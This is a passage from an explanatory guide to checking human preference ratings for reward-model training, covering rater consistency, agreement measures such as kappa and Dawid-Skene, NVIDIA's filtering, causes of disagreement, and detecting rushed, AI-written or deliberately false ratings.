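Some careful choices may still be close to random. A rater who reads two equally good greetings and has to choose one may well choose the other next time. Under the careful-or-guessing model, part of this inconsistency would count as carelessness unless the developer set δ high enough. Repeating such pairs is a poor test of effort, especially if the form doesn't allow ties.

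### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Filtering raters for consistency can also change which opinions the data contains. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

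The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point gap, so people with strict views may look consistent partly because their scores are near the top of the scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

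Before removing any raters, a developer could compare the average choices of those who would stay with the average choices of those who would go. If the groups lean in different directions, the developer should read some of their written reasons to find out why.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of real comparisons. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

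| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the overall rate is about 57 to 78 percent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the 75 judgements came from only ten people. The form also allowed ties, so a person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent, though that is a much smaller change than switching sides.

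Even so, 68 percent is far from the 99 percent implied by a δ of 0.02. If all ten people were fully careful and 68 percent is the true rate, δ would be 0.64. The developer would then need about 1,900 repeats instead of 50 to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80 percent of the time. Some of the ten were probably careless at times, which would make δ smaller. But the retest involved subjective choices between two plausible answers, where repeats were supposed to have their biggest advantage over expert checks.

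The project responded by testing its reward models only on pairs that people had marked "much better". Developers could also mostly repeat such pairs when measuring a rater's effort. Repeating a few pairs with slight preferences would still help them estimate how firm those preferences are across the whole project.

### Using both checks together

Known-answer items and repeated questions miss different problems, so looking at both scores together can suggest what has gone wrong. The table assumes that the developer mostly repeats clear comparisons.

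| Known-answer items | Repeats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly match | The rater is careful, at least on clear comparisons |
| Mostly right | Often differ | The rater has learned to spot the known-answer items, or the repeated comparisons were closer than they seemed |
| About half right | Mostly match | The rater follows a fixed habit, such as choosing the longer answer |
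| Almost all wrong | Mostly match | The rater is reading the scale backwards |
| About half right | Match about half the time | The rater is guessing |

Ratings from someone who scores near zero on the known-answer items are more useful than ratings from someone who scores near 50 percent. A rater who gets 19 of 20 wrong can clearly tell good answers from bad ones, but has probably read the scale backwards. If the reviewer confirms this, the developer may be able to recover the earlier ratings by reversing them. A score near 50 percent suggests guessing, and reversing guesses doesn't reveal a preference, so another rater has to judge those comparisons again.

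## Comparing raters with one another

When several people rate the same comparison, the developer can see where they disagree without deciding the correct rating in advance. But agreement is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because raters can agree on a wrong rating or disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. Two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, so the developer needs to know how far a figure exceeds chance. Cohen's kappa measures this:

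kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater picked the first answer as often as they do now, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 comparisons. Kappa depends on how often each of them picks the first answer.

| Each rater picks the first answer | Both pick the first | Both pick the second | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
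|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80 times | 70 | 10 | 20 | 68% | 0.38 |

In the second row, both raters would pick the first answer by chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and the second 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, for a total chance agreement of 68 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

The lower kappa doesn't show that these raters are worse. If a stronger model wrote most of the first answers, careful raters would usually pick the first, so much of their agreement would be expected by chance and kappa would be low. Showing the answers in random order avoids this. Each rater then picks the first answer about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one.

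Kappa can be very low when nearly all the judgements are the same. Two people checked the material for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI models should use remembered preferences. On one question they agreed 97.75 percent of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77 percent, so kappa was −0.010. On another, one person accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which makes kappa exactly zero. The two found so few faults that these figures are almost no evidence of whether they would notice the same ones.

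Ratings with several levels need a measure that takes account of how far apart two raters are. Weighted kappa does this, usually by squaring the distance between their scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between two raters' scores for the same comparison, and D_e is the average expected if their scores were paired at random. If D_o is 2 and D_e is 8, weighted kappa is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. NVIDIA's preference scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Two raters who choose −3 and 3 add 36 to the sum of squared distances, while two who choose −1 and 1 add 4. Raters who choose 1 and 3 also add 4, although they agree on which answer is better, so a developer should also report raw agreement on which answer is better.

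Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates the disagreement expected by chance from everyone's pooled ratings. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and different ways of measuring distance. Fleiss's kappa also covers more than two raters, but its standard form requires the same number of ratings for every comparison.

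Raters can also agree closely when their weighted kappa is low. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.791 for helpfulness scores and 0.428 for coherence scores. But nearly all the answers were coherent, so the coherence scores varied much less. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, raters were closer together on coherence, where the average squared distance between their scores was about 0.48, compared with about 0.67 for helpfulness.

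### Published agreement figures

The early RLHF projects reported raw agreement. In OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In the InstructGPT paper of 2022, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a separate group of raters did so 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, also from 2022, reports about 63 percent agreement between its researchers and its raters.

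Recent figures for similar choices are not much higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three people re-rate 500 pairs of music clips for *CMI-RewardBench*, and their choices matched the original labels about 75 percent of the time.

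In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing AI systems that judge other AI systems, three people each compared the same 150 pairs, with an alpha of 0.350. They all agreed on 77 pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two raters agreed on about 68 percent of pairs on average. Kappa for two raters at a time ranged from 0.12 to 0.63, a variation that the alpha for the whole group does not show.

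People may have become better at rating despite these figures. Comparing two long reports may be harder than comparing two summaries, and the differences between models' answers may get smaller as the models improve.

A model can match raters more often than they match one another. If 69 percent of people prefer answer A, two raters will agree 0.69² + 0.31² = 57 percent of the time, while a model that always picks A will match a rater 69 percent of the time. In *PADMÉ*, for example, alpha for the three people was 0.383 on the filtered pairs, and it rose to 0.496 when the dataset's synthetic label replaced one person. Agreement between raters is sometimes mistaken for the highest accuracy a model could reach, as when *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper bound for models trained on its ratings.

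Some projects report much higher agreement. *Omni-Reward*, which gave raters a written criterion for each comparison, reports an alpha of 0.701. It also removed 15 percent of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus, which would have raised the alpha if it was calculated only on the remaining samples. Cheng and colleagues trained their video raters in repeated rounds until agreement stopped changing, then measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 pairs. Clear criteria and joint training probably help, but video pairs may also be easier to judge.

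Many projects publish no figure for rater agreement. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long AI-written text. More than half of the papers didn't report whether the raters agreed.

### How NVIDIA's filtering raises agreement

The highest agreement figures come from NVIDIA, which calculates them after removing much of the disagreement. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues keep the three most similar ratings of each comparison, drop the comparison if those ratings are more than two points apart, and otherwise average them to get the overall preference.

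The effect is clearest in a comparison that five people score −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. Two prefer the first answer and three prefer the second. The mean of all five ratings is 0.4, which rounds to zero, so a developer who used that mean and followed NVIDIA's rule for training would leave the comparison out. NVIDIA's method keeps only 1, 2 and 2, whose mean of 1.67 rounds to 2. A three-to-two split therefore becomes a unanimous verdict that the second answer is "better".

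The rule for dropping comparisons also has a gap, because a comparison with five usable ratings always passes, however badly the raters disagree. On a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, at least three of the five ratings must favour the same answer, and ratings that favour the same answer can't be more than two points apart. The disputed comparisons may be the ones with five ratings, since NVIDIA recruited two extra raters for HelpSteer2 whenever the first three gave helpfulness scores more than two points apart.

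Earlier NVIDIA data shows how much filtering can change the figure. Wang and colleagues give three values for HelpSteer2-Preference:

| Ratings included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| Three most similar per comparison, with large disagreements dropped | 0.843 |
| As above, without comparisons whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

NVIDIA's later paper compares the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference with the earlier 0.878. Comparing it with 0.843 is fairer, because both figures include comparisons whose average rounds to zero.

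Even random ratings would show high agreement after this kind of filtering. If three people picked among the six scores at random, their ratings would be within two points of one another about 28 percent of the time. If the developer kept only those comparisons, weighted kappa would be about 0.83. NVIDIA dropped about 10 percent of the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference for large disagreements, and its raw kappa of 0.489 is well above chance, so its raters were not guessing. But the filtered figure is a poor measure of how well they agreed. To judge agreement, a buyer of ratings needs kappa before filtering and the share of ratings removed.

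Scale AI's raters give stronger verdicts, which also affects the figures. Weighted kappa is 0.857 for Translated's multilingual prompts and 0.896 for Scale AI's general ones. But the average squared distance between raters, calculated roughly from the spread of the overall preferences, is almost the same, at 0.83 for Translated and 0.87 for Scale AI. Most of the gap in kappa therefore seems to come from Translated's narrower range of scores. To compare the suppliers properly, the developer would have to give both the same comparisons.

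### Estimating each rater's reliability

Agreement figures for a whole group don't identify its weaker raters. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, uses comparisons that several people have rated to estimate the right answers and each rater's reliability together.

The method starts with the majority's choice as a provisional answer to each comparison and measures each rater's reliability by how often they match it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to more reliable raters, and uses the new answers to update each rater's reliability. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

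Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rate the same ten comparisons. All three agree on four, Cal disagrees with the other two on four, and Ann and Ben are each the odd one out on one. Ann and Ben each match the majority on nine comparisons, and Cal matches it on six.

A choice has odds of 9 to 1 of being correct if the rater is right 90 percent of the time, and 1.5 to 1 if the rater is right 60 percent of the time. On the comparison where Ann disagrees with the other two raters, their combined odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, against 9 for her answer. The majority's answer therefore has a probability of 13.5 / 22.5, or 60 percent, instead of counting as certain. Where Cal disagrees with the other two, the majority's answer has a probability of 98 percent.

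With these new probabilities, Cal's estimated reliability falls from 60 to 52 percent. After several more rounds it settles at 50 percent, the same as guessing, while Ann and Ben settle at about 89 percent. This makes sense because Cal agrees with each of them on only five of the ten comparisons. Where Ann and Ben disagree, the method eventually gives each answer a 50 percent chance, whereas Cal would have decided the result under a majority vote.

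Ten comparisons are far too few to judge Cal reliably. With more data, the full method estimates two accuracy rates for each rater, one for comparisons where the first answer is right and one for those where the second is right. A rater who favours the first answer will have a high rate when the first answer is right and a low rate when the second is.

The method fails when most raters share a mistake. Suppose three raters compare ten pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in five of them. Two raters always choose the longer answer, while the third judges carefully. The first two agree on all ten pairs, and the careful rater agrees with them on five. The method would rate the first two as perfect and the careful rater as no better than chance, because it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently and so treats the agreement between the first two as evidence that they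 are right.

If raters tend to prefer longer answers, collecting more ratings from people with the same habit would only make the wrong result look more certain. Including items where the shorter answer is known to be better would expose the problem. The developer can also enter the correct choices for those items into the calculation as fixed values.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that every comparison has one right answer, so a careful rater with unusual tastes will get a low reliability score, just as a careless one would.

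### Disagreement that isn't error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a comparison as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters disputed 39 percent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

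Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each to see whether they agreed on the causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
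| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. In one answer, the model describes itself as a server in ordinary sentences. In the other, it shows a command prompt as if the user had logged in. The instruction supports both readings, so a rater who expects a description and a rater who expects a simulation will prefer different answers.

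Raters also interpret "helpful" differently. For example, a user who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks for an explanation. One answer discusses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other explains only the absurdity of applying quantum mechanics to everyday objects. Which answer is more helpful depends on how much the user already knows, which raters have to guess.

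Other disagreements come from differences in raters' values. In one example, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and the model rejects the idea in one answer and lists methods in the other. Raters may read the prompt the same way and still disagree about what the model should do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rating errors. The table partly supports this, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters. A disagreement about length can also involve a defect. Under NVIDIA's order of priorities, a rater who chose a wrong answer because it was shorter would express a real preference but break the guideline.

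The weighted kappas for this data are low. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 before filtering. The HelpSteer2 figure is lower than the 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference partly because the researchers inferred preferences from differences in helpfulness scores, whereas raters for HelpSteer2-Preference compared responses directly. Neither figure measures how much of the disagreement a better guideline could remove.

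### How many raters a comparison needs

When only a few raters judge each comparison, they can appear to agree on something that divides people evenly. If half the population prefers each answer, three raters will be unanimous 25 percent of the time and five raters about 6 percent of the time. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found nearly even splits on about a quarter of the chatbot conversations that its raters judged for safety, and warns that three to five raters could easily miss them.

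More raters per comparison means fewer comparisons for the same money. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off for tests that use human ratings to decide which of two AI models is better. They simulated human ratings based on real datasets, including comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. They also simulated a model A that responded as the people did and a model B that did the same with some noise added, so a reliable test should find that A is better.

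They varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to find the smallest total number of ratings that gave a statistically significant result. The best combination depended on how they scored the models.

| Dataset | Matching the majority's verdict | Matching the full split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
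| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, concludes that tests meant to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item for reliable results, and that three to five are often too few. For tests that use only the majority's verdict, it recommends adding more items.

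*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also favours rating more items when the aim is to rank systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

The simulation in the first Google and Rochester study treated every rating as independent. Real raters judge many items, and a strict rater is likely to be strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by following the same raters across items. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result on majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500. The researchers recommend using more raters per item. It also seems sensible to avoid giving whole batches to the same few people.

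None of these studies tested how many ratings per comparison produce the best reward model. The Google and Rochester results are also simulations, and none of the datasets contains preference ratings. Still, training that uses only a chosen and a rejected answer resembles the majority-verdict case, so it seems reasonable for a developer to spend most of the budget on new comparisons and a smaller share on measuring agreement.

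In the example project from the earlier sections, 100 raters make 40,000 ratings a week. The developer could have three people rate each of 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons and one person rate each of another 34,000. Each rater would then make an average of 60 ratings a week that the developer can compare with other people's. Three ratings are too few to show how divided people are on a particular comparison. Even with 20 ratings, the margin of error on an even split is about 22 percentage points either way.

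Extra raters are most useful on disputed comparisons. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added two raters when the first three disagreed strongly. The average was 3.41 raters per sample, which suggests that about a fifth of the samples got the extra two. The developer should calculate the project's rater agreement from the original random sample, because the comparisons that get extra ratings are more disputed than usual.

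### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The reviewer needs the prompt, both answers, and each rater's scores and written reasons. The example procedure below deals with factual mistakes first because they are the easiest to settle.

1. **Check the facts.** Test each claim in the written reasons, as in the review of the recipe rating. If one rater missed a wrong amount or date, return that rating for correction. If the disagreement disappears, it was a mistake.
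2. **Compare readings of the prompt.** Write down what each rater thinks the user wanted. If the prompt supports both readings, as with the PostgreSQL server, mark it as ambiguous and record no defect.
3. **Look up the rule.** If the guideline clearly settles the matter, the rater who departed from it has a defect. If it is silent or contradicts itself, the fault is in the guideline. Someone has to add a rule, and reviewers should recheck earlier ratings that it affects.
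4. **Look for a pattern.** See whether the same rater often disagrees with others on one subject. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists poor training and missing skills among the causes of low agreement, and suggests a test with known answers to identify them. If disagreements cluster on one type of prompt and involve many raters, the guideline is the likelier cause.
5. **Record what remains as a difference of opinion.** Keep every rating and note what divides the raters, for example "short answer or full explanation". A rater who gives a different answer to a repeated item may have had no firm preference.

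Reviewers should collect the original ratings before anyone discusses the comparison, because raters may feel pressure to fall in with the group.

Some differences of opinion need a decision from the developer. Tallam gives the example of a customer service chatbot that could offer an immediate refund or first try to fix the problem. Raters may disagree about which is better, but this is a question of company policy, and she argues that the company shouldn't leave it to a majority vote among contractors. Once the company decides, it adds the answer to the guideline, and later disagreements on the same point count as ordinary defects.

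Better guidelines probably raise agreement, though the published evidence is hard to interpret. During the HelpSteer2 project, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified how its rules applied to difficult cases. But over the same period, NVIDIA began keeping only the three most similar ratings, and its supplier removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA and the supplier eventually excluded about half of all ratings. Some of the gain must have come from removing the people and ratings that disagreed, whether or not they were wrong.

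### Whether to drop contested comparisons

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA drop contested comparisons because they can't confidently estimate which answer people prefer, and training on an uncertain label may add noise. This is a good reason when the raters misunderstood the task or checked the facts badly. Dropping a comparison also takes less work than investigating it, and a project with plenty of data may not need it.

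The main objection to dropping disputed comparisons is that they aren't a random sample. If raters often disagree about length, format and safety, dropping these comparisons removes much of the evidence that raters are divided on them. The reward model is then trained mostly on comparisons where raters agreed, but it still has to score answers they would dispute when it is used to train the main model.

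Keeping every rating preserves some of this evidence. If five raters split three to two, the Bradley-Terry penalty for that comparison is lowest when the reward model gives the favoured answer a 60 percent chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only the three ratings on the winning side, a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

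Keeping all the ratings doesn't solve the problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority verdicts and others on every individual rating, and both kinds tended to favour one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. In HelpSteer2, for example, a model trained on combined helpfulness scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

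Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better than standard reward models at telling disputed comparisons from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A developer who wants to use disagreement in training may therefore need a different kind of reward model as well as the full set of ratings.

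With a standard reward model, it seems best to correct mistakes, leave out comparisons that nobody can interpret, and keep every rating where raters have a real difference of opinion. A developer that prefers to train without these contested comparisons should at least keep a random sample of them to test whether the reward model strongly favours one answer where people are evenly split.

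## Hurried, machine-written and deliberately false ratings

Keeping every real difference of opinion makes sense only if the ratings record what raters thought, and some ratings don't. A rater may rush and choose without reading both answers, let an AI tool write the reason or make the choice, or deliberately pick the worse answer. All three can produce records that look identical. In the recipe example, any of them could have led to the rating "A much better" and a fluent reason with a false claim about the stock.

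The developer still needs to find out what happened, because each case calls for a different response.

| What happened | What is wrong with the ratings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rater rushed | Some are close to guesses, others are sound | Return the affected ratings and check whether the rater had enough time |
| An AI tool wrote the reason | The choice may be the rater's own, but the reason is poor evidence for it | Ask for a new reason in the rater's own words |
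| An AI tool made the choice | They record the tool's preference | Discard them and have someone else rate the comparisons |
| The rater chose falsely on purpose | Nobody can tell which ones are honest | Set aside all the person's work and give them no more |

### What reviewers on OpenAI projects look for

According to a document for reviewers that Cox quotes, reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate. They also may not run a rater's text through GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors are unreliable. They are told to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Signs of AI use include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work.

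Three contractors confirmed to Cox that reviewers may not use AI, and two said people had been let go for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

All these contractors are anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which is an impression rather than a rate. Mercor's spokesperson confirmed on the record that "Our contracts strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". The spokesperson added that Mercor invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task, but gave no numbers. OpenAI made no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia.

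Contractors also post examples of work in Slack channels and ask one another whether it is AI-generated. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes. Colleagues probably judge by the same signs that prompted the question, so their agreement doesn't show that most suspicions are correct.

### How often online workers used AI in 2023

Two experiments from 2023 measured AI use in a writing task. In the earlier one, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, then applied it to the workers' 46 new summaries. It classified 21 of them (46 percent) as machine-written at the usual threshold and 15 (33 percent) at a stricter one.

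The researchers also logged copying and pasting. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. GPTZero, which wasn't trained for the task, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They first estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI. They then divided 720 people among nine versions of the task, which used different requests and obstacles. The table shows the estimated share of AI use in each version.

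| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Summarise "in your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking people not to use AI, while also making it harder to use, cut AI use by a little over 40 percent. The request alone did much less. Disabling pasting deprives the audit of paste logs as evidence, and would also rule out a form that asks raters to paste the passages that decided their choice.

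Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had left strong evidence of AI use admitted it. This evidence included text copied from ChatGPT's web page along with the summary, and impossibly short completion times.

The summaries marked as machine-written kept 40.1 percent of the abstracts' essential terms, while the others kept 31.2 percent. A reviewer who judges written reasons by their quality may therefore be most likely to approve the machine-written ones. The machine-written summaries were also much more similar to one another. If several raters take their choices from the same chatbot, they will probably agree unusually often, and the Dawid-Skene method could then rank them as the most reliable raters.

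Neither experiment involved preference ratings. Choosing an answer and writing a sentence takes less effort than summarising a medical abstract, so raters may have less to gain from using AI. But they may write hundreds of reasons a week, which could make AI more tempting. Veselovsky and colleagues expected their estimates to go out of date quickly as tools and habits changed. Cox's report shows that suppliers still regarded AI use as a problem in 2026, but the 2023 percentages don't indicate how common it is now.

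### Spam on a Scale AI project

In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project that was supposed to use specialists to help train Google's AI. Landymore summarises the findings in a Futurism article, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what internal documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by GPT. Former contractors said that many of the people responsible still got paid because there weren't enough reviewers to catch them.

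One former manager said clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. If so, some of the false information may have come from people who lacked the knowledge for the work, and a count of "spam" would include both them and people who never tried. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector of the kind that the document in Cox's report rules out.

A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Even if those safeguards worked, dealing with spam would have left the reviewers less time for ratings that needed careful judgement.

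### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. They had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work, and doubted that their choices mattered much among those of hundreds of other raters. IBTimes Australia quotes them as finishing, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

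This is one anonymous admission, so it can't show how common sabotage is, but it does show that one person can mix careless and deliberately false ratings. A rater who chose randomly half the time and deliberately wrongly the other half would get about 25 percent of known-answer items right. That is lower than the score from guessing on every item, but higher than the near-zero score of someone who reads the scale backwards.

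The written reasons can help explain a very low score. Someone who has misread the scale will usually argue for the answer they meant to choose, as in the salmon and soup example, and should be corrected rather than accused of sabotage. Reversing the ratings can work when the rater misread the scale, but it is a bad idea for a saboteur's ratings because some may be random and others honest.

### What a time log can show

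A time log records when a rater opened a comparison and when they submitted the rating. Sometimes the time between the two is too short for the rater to have read everything. If the prompt and answers total 356 words and the rater submits after ten seconds, they would have had to read over 2,100 words a minute to finish.

A rater who finishes quickly may not have needed to read everything. If a user asks for a reply in French and one answer is in German, the first line of each may be enough. A long time proves even less, because the log looks the same whether the rater was checking a date or taking a break. Reviewers should therefore compare a rater's times with other people's on the same comparison, or at least on ones of similar length and difficulty.

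Averages can also hide a change during the day. A rater who usually takes 90 seconds per rating but drops to 20 in the last hour of each shift may simply be tired. Looking at the ratings from that hour would show whether their quality fell too.

### Watching raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) gives a more detailed record of how raters read. The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, with three people for each pair. The form blurred all the text, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, so the researchers could estimate which words people read, in what order and for how long.

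Participants reread some of the text in 54 percent of the comparisons. They went back to the answer they eventually chose more often (38.4 percent) than to the one they rejected (25.4 percent). They also tended to skip words near the end of an answer, especially the rejected one, which suggests that people often decide partway through.

The researchers then compared pairs of raters who agreed on a comparison with pairs who didn't.

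| Average | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word of the answers | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between the prompt and the answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The raters who agreed were slightly faster, by about six seconds for two answers of average length (272 words in total). The share of words read did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Raters returned to earlier passages more often when they agreed, and went back and forth between the two answers more often when they disagreed.

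The results don't show that reading faster improves judgement, because an easy comparison could produce both quick reading and agreement. Two raters who both skip the last line of a long answer may also agree because they missed the same error. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat fast or partial reading as a defect in itself. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of answers. For the recipe rating, a question about the amount of stock would be better evidence of how well the rater read the answer than the recorded time of 48 seconds.

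Reading traces also have limits. A mouse resting on a word doesn't prove the rater read it, and some people in a pilot study complained that revealing the text slowed them down. The participants were all native English speakers, so their reading times would be a poor standard for someone working in a second language. A trace also doesn't show a rater's intentions. A saboteur has to read both answers to know which is worse, so their trace may look very careful.

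Monitoring can also harm the people it covers. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in 2026 that Mercor faced lawsuits after a security breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, along with recorded interviews and facial data. It also reported that Scale AI had agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring. Recording activity only inside the rating form would leave much less data to leak.

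### Accusing the wrong person

Suppose 5 of 100 raters use AI, and 60 percent of them have very repetitive wording, compared with 10 percent of the raters who don't. On average, 3 AI users and 9.5 other raters will have very repetitive wording, so a rater who has it is only 24 percent likely to be using AI.

A second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first raises the chance to 65 percent, and a third such sign raises it to 92 percent, which is why it makes sense to judge the signs together. However, signs often occur together for innocent reasons. A rater who has settled on a few standard phrases will repeat wording and also work faster, so these two signs are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

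Rating guidelines can also make honest writing look machine-written, because rules such as NVIDIA's fixed opening sentence make raters' reasons more alike. A reviewer looking for signs of AI should ignore the prescribed wording.

Raters who write in a second language seem especially likely to be wrongly accused of submitting machine-written reasons. They may rely on set phrases they learned in class, or write more formally than a native speaker would. They may also choose an answer themselves and then use a tool to correct their English. Raters should know before they start whether this is allowed. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that AI use is not always cheating, and that it isn't obvious whether text written with a spellchecker counts as machine-written. If the developer needs only the choice, it could let raters write their reasons in their first language and find reviewers who can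 read them.

Landymore reports that, in response to spam, Scale AI memos and guidelines called for turning away or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule would exclude every honest rater in those countries and do nothing about dishonest raters elsewhere.

A fair procedure starts with several kinds of evidence, such as written reasons, completion times and scores on questions with known answers. A second reviewer should then judge the reasons without knowing which rater is under suspicion. Mixing the suspected rater's reasons with other people's would help, because a reviewer who has just seen someone ask whether a reason is AI-written is already looking for signs of it.

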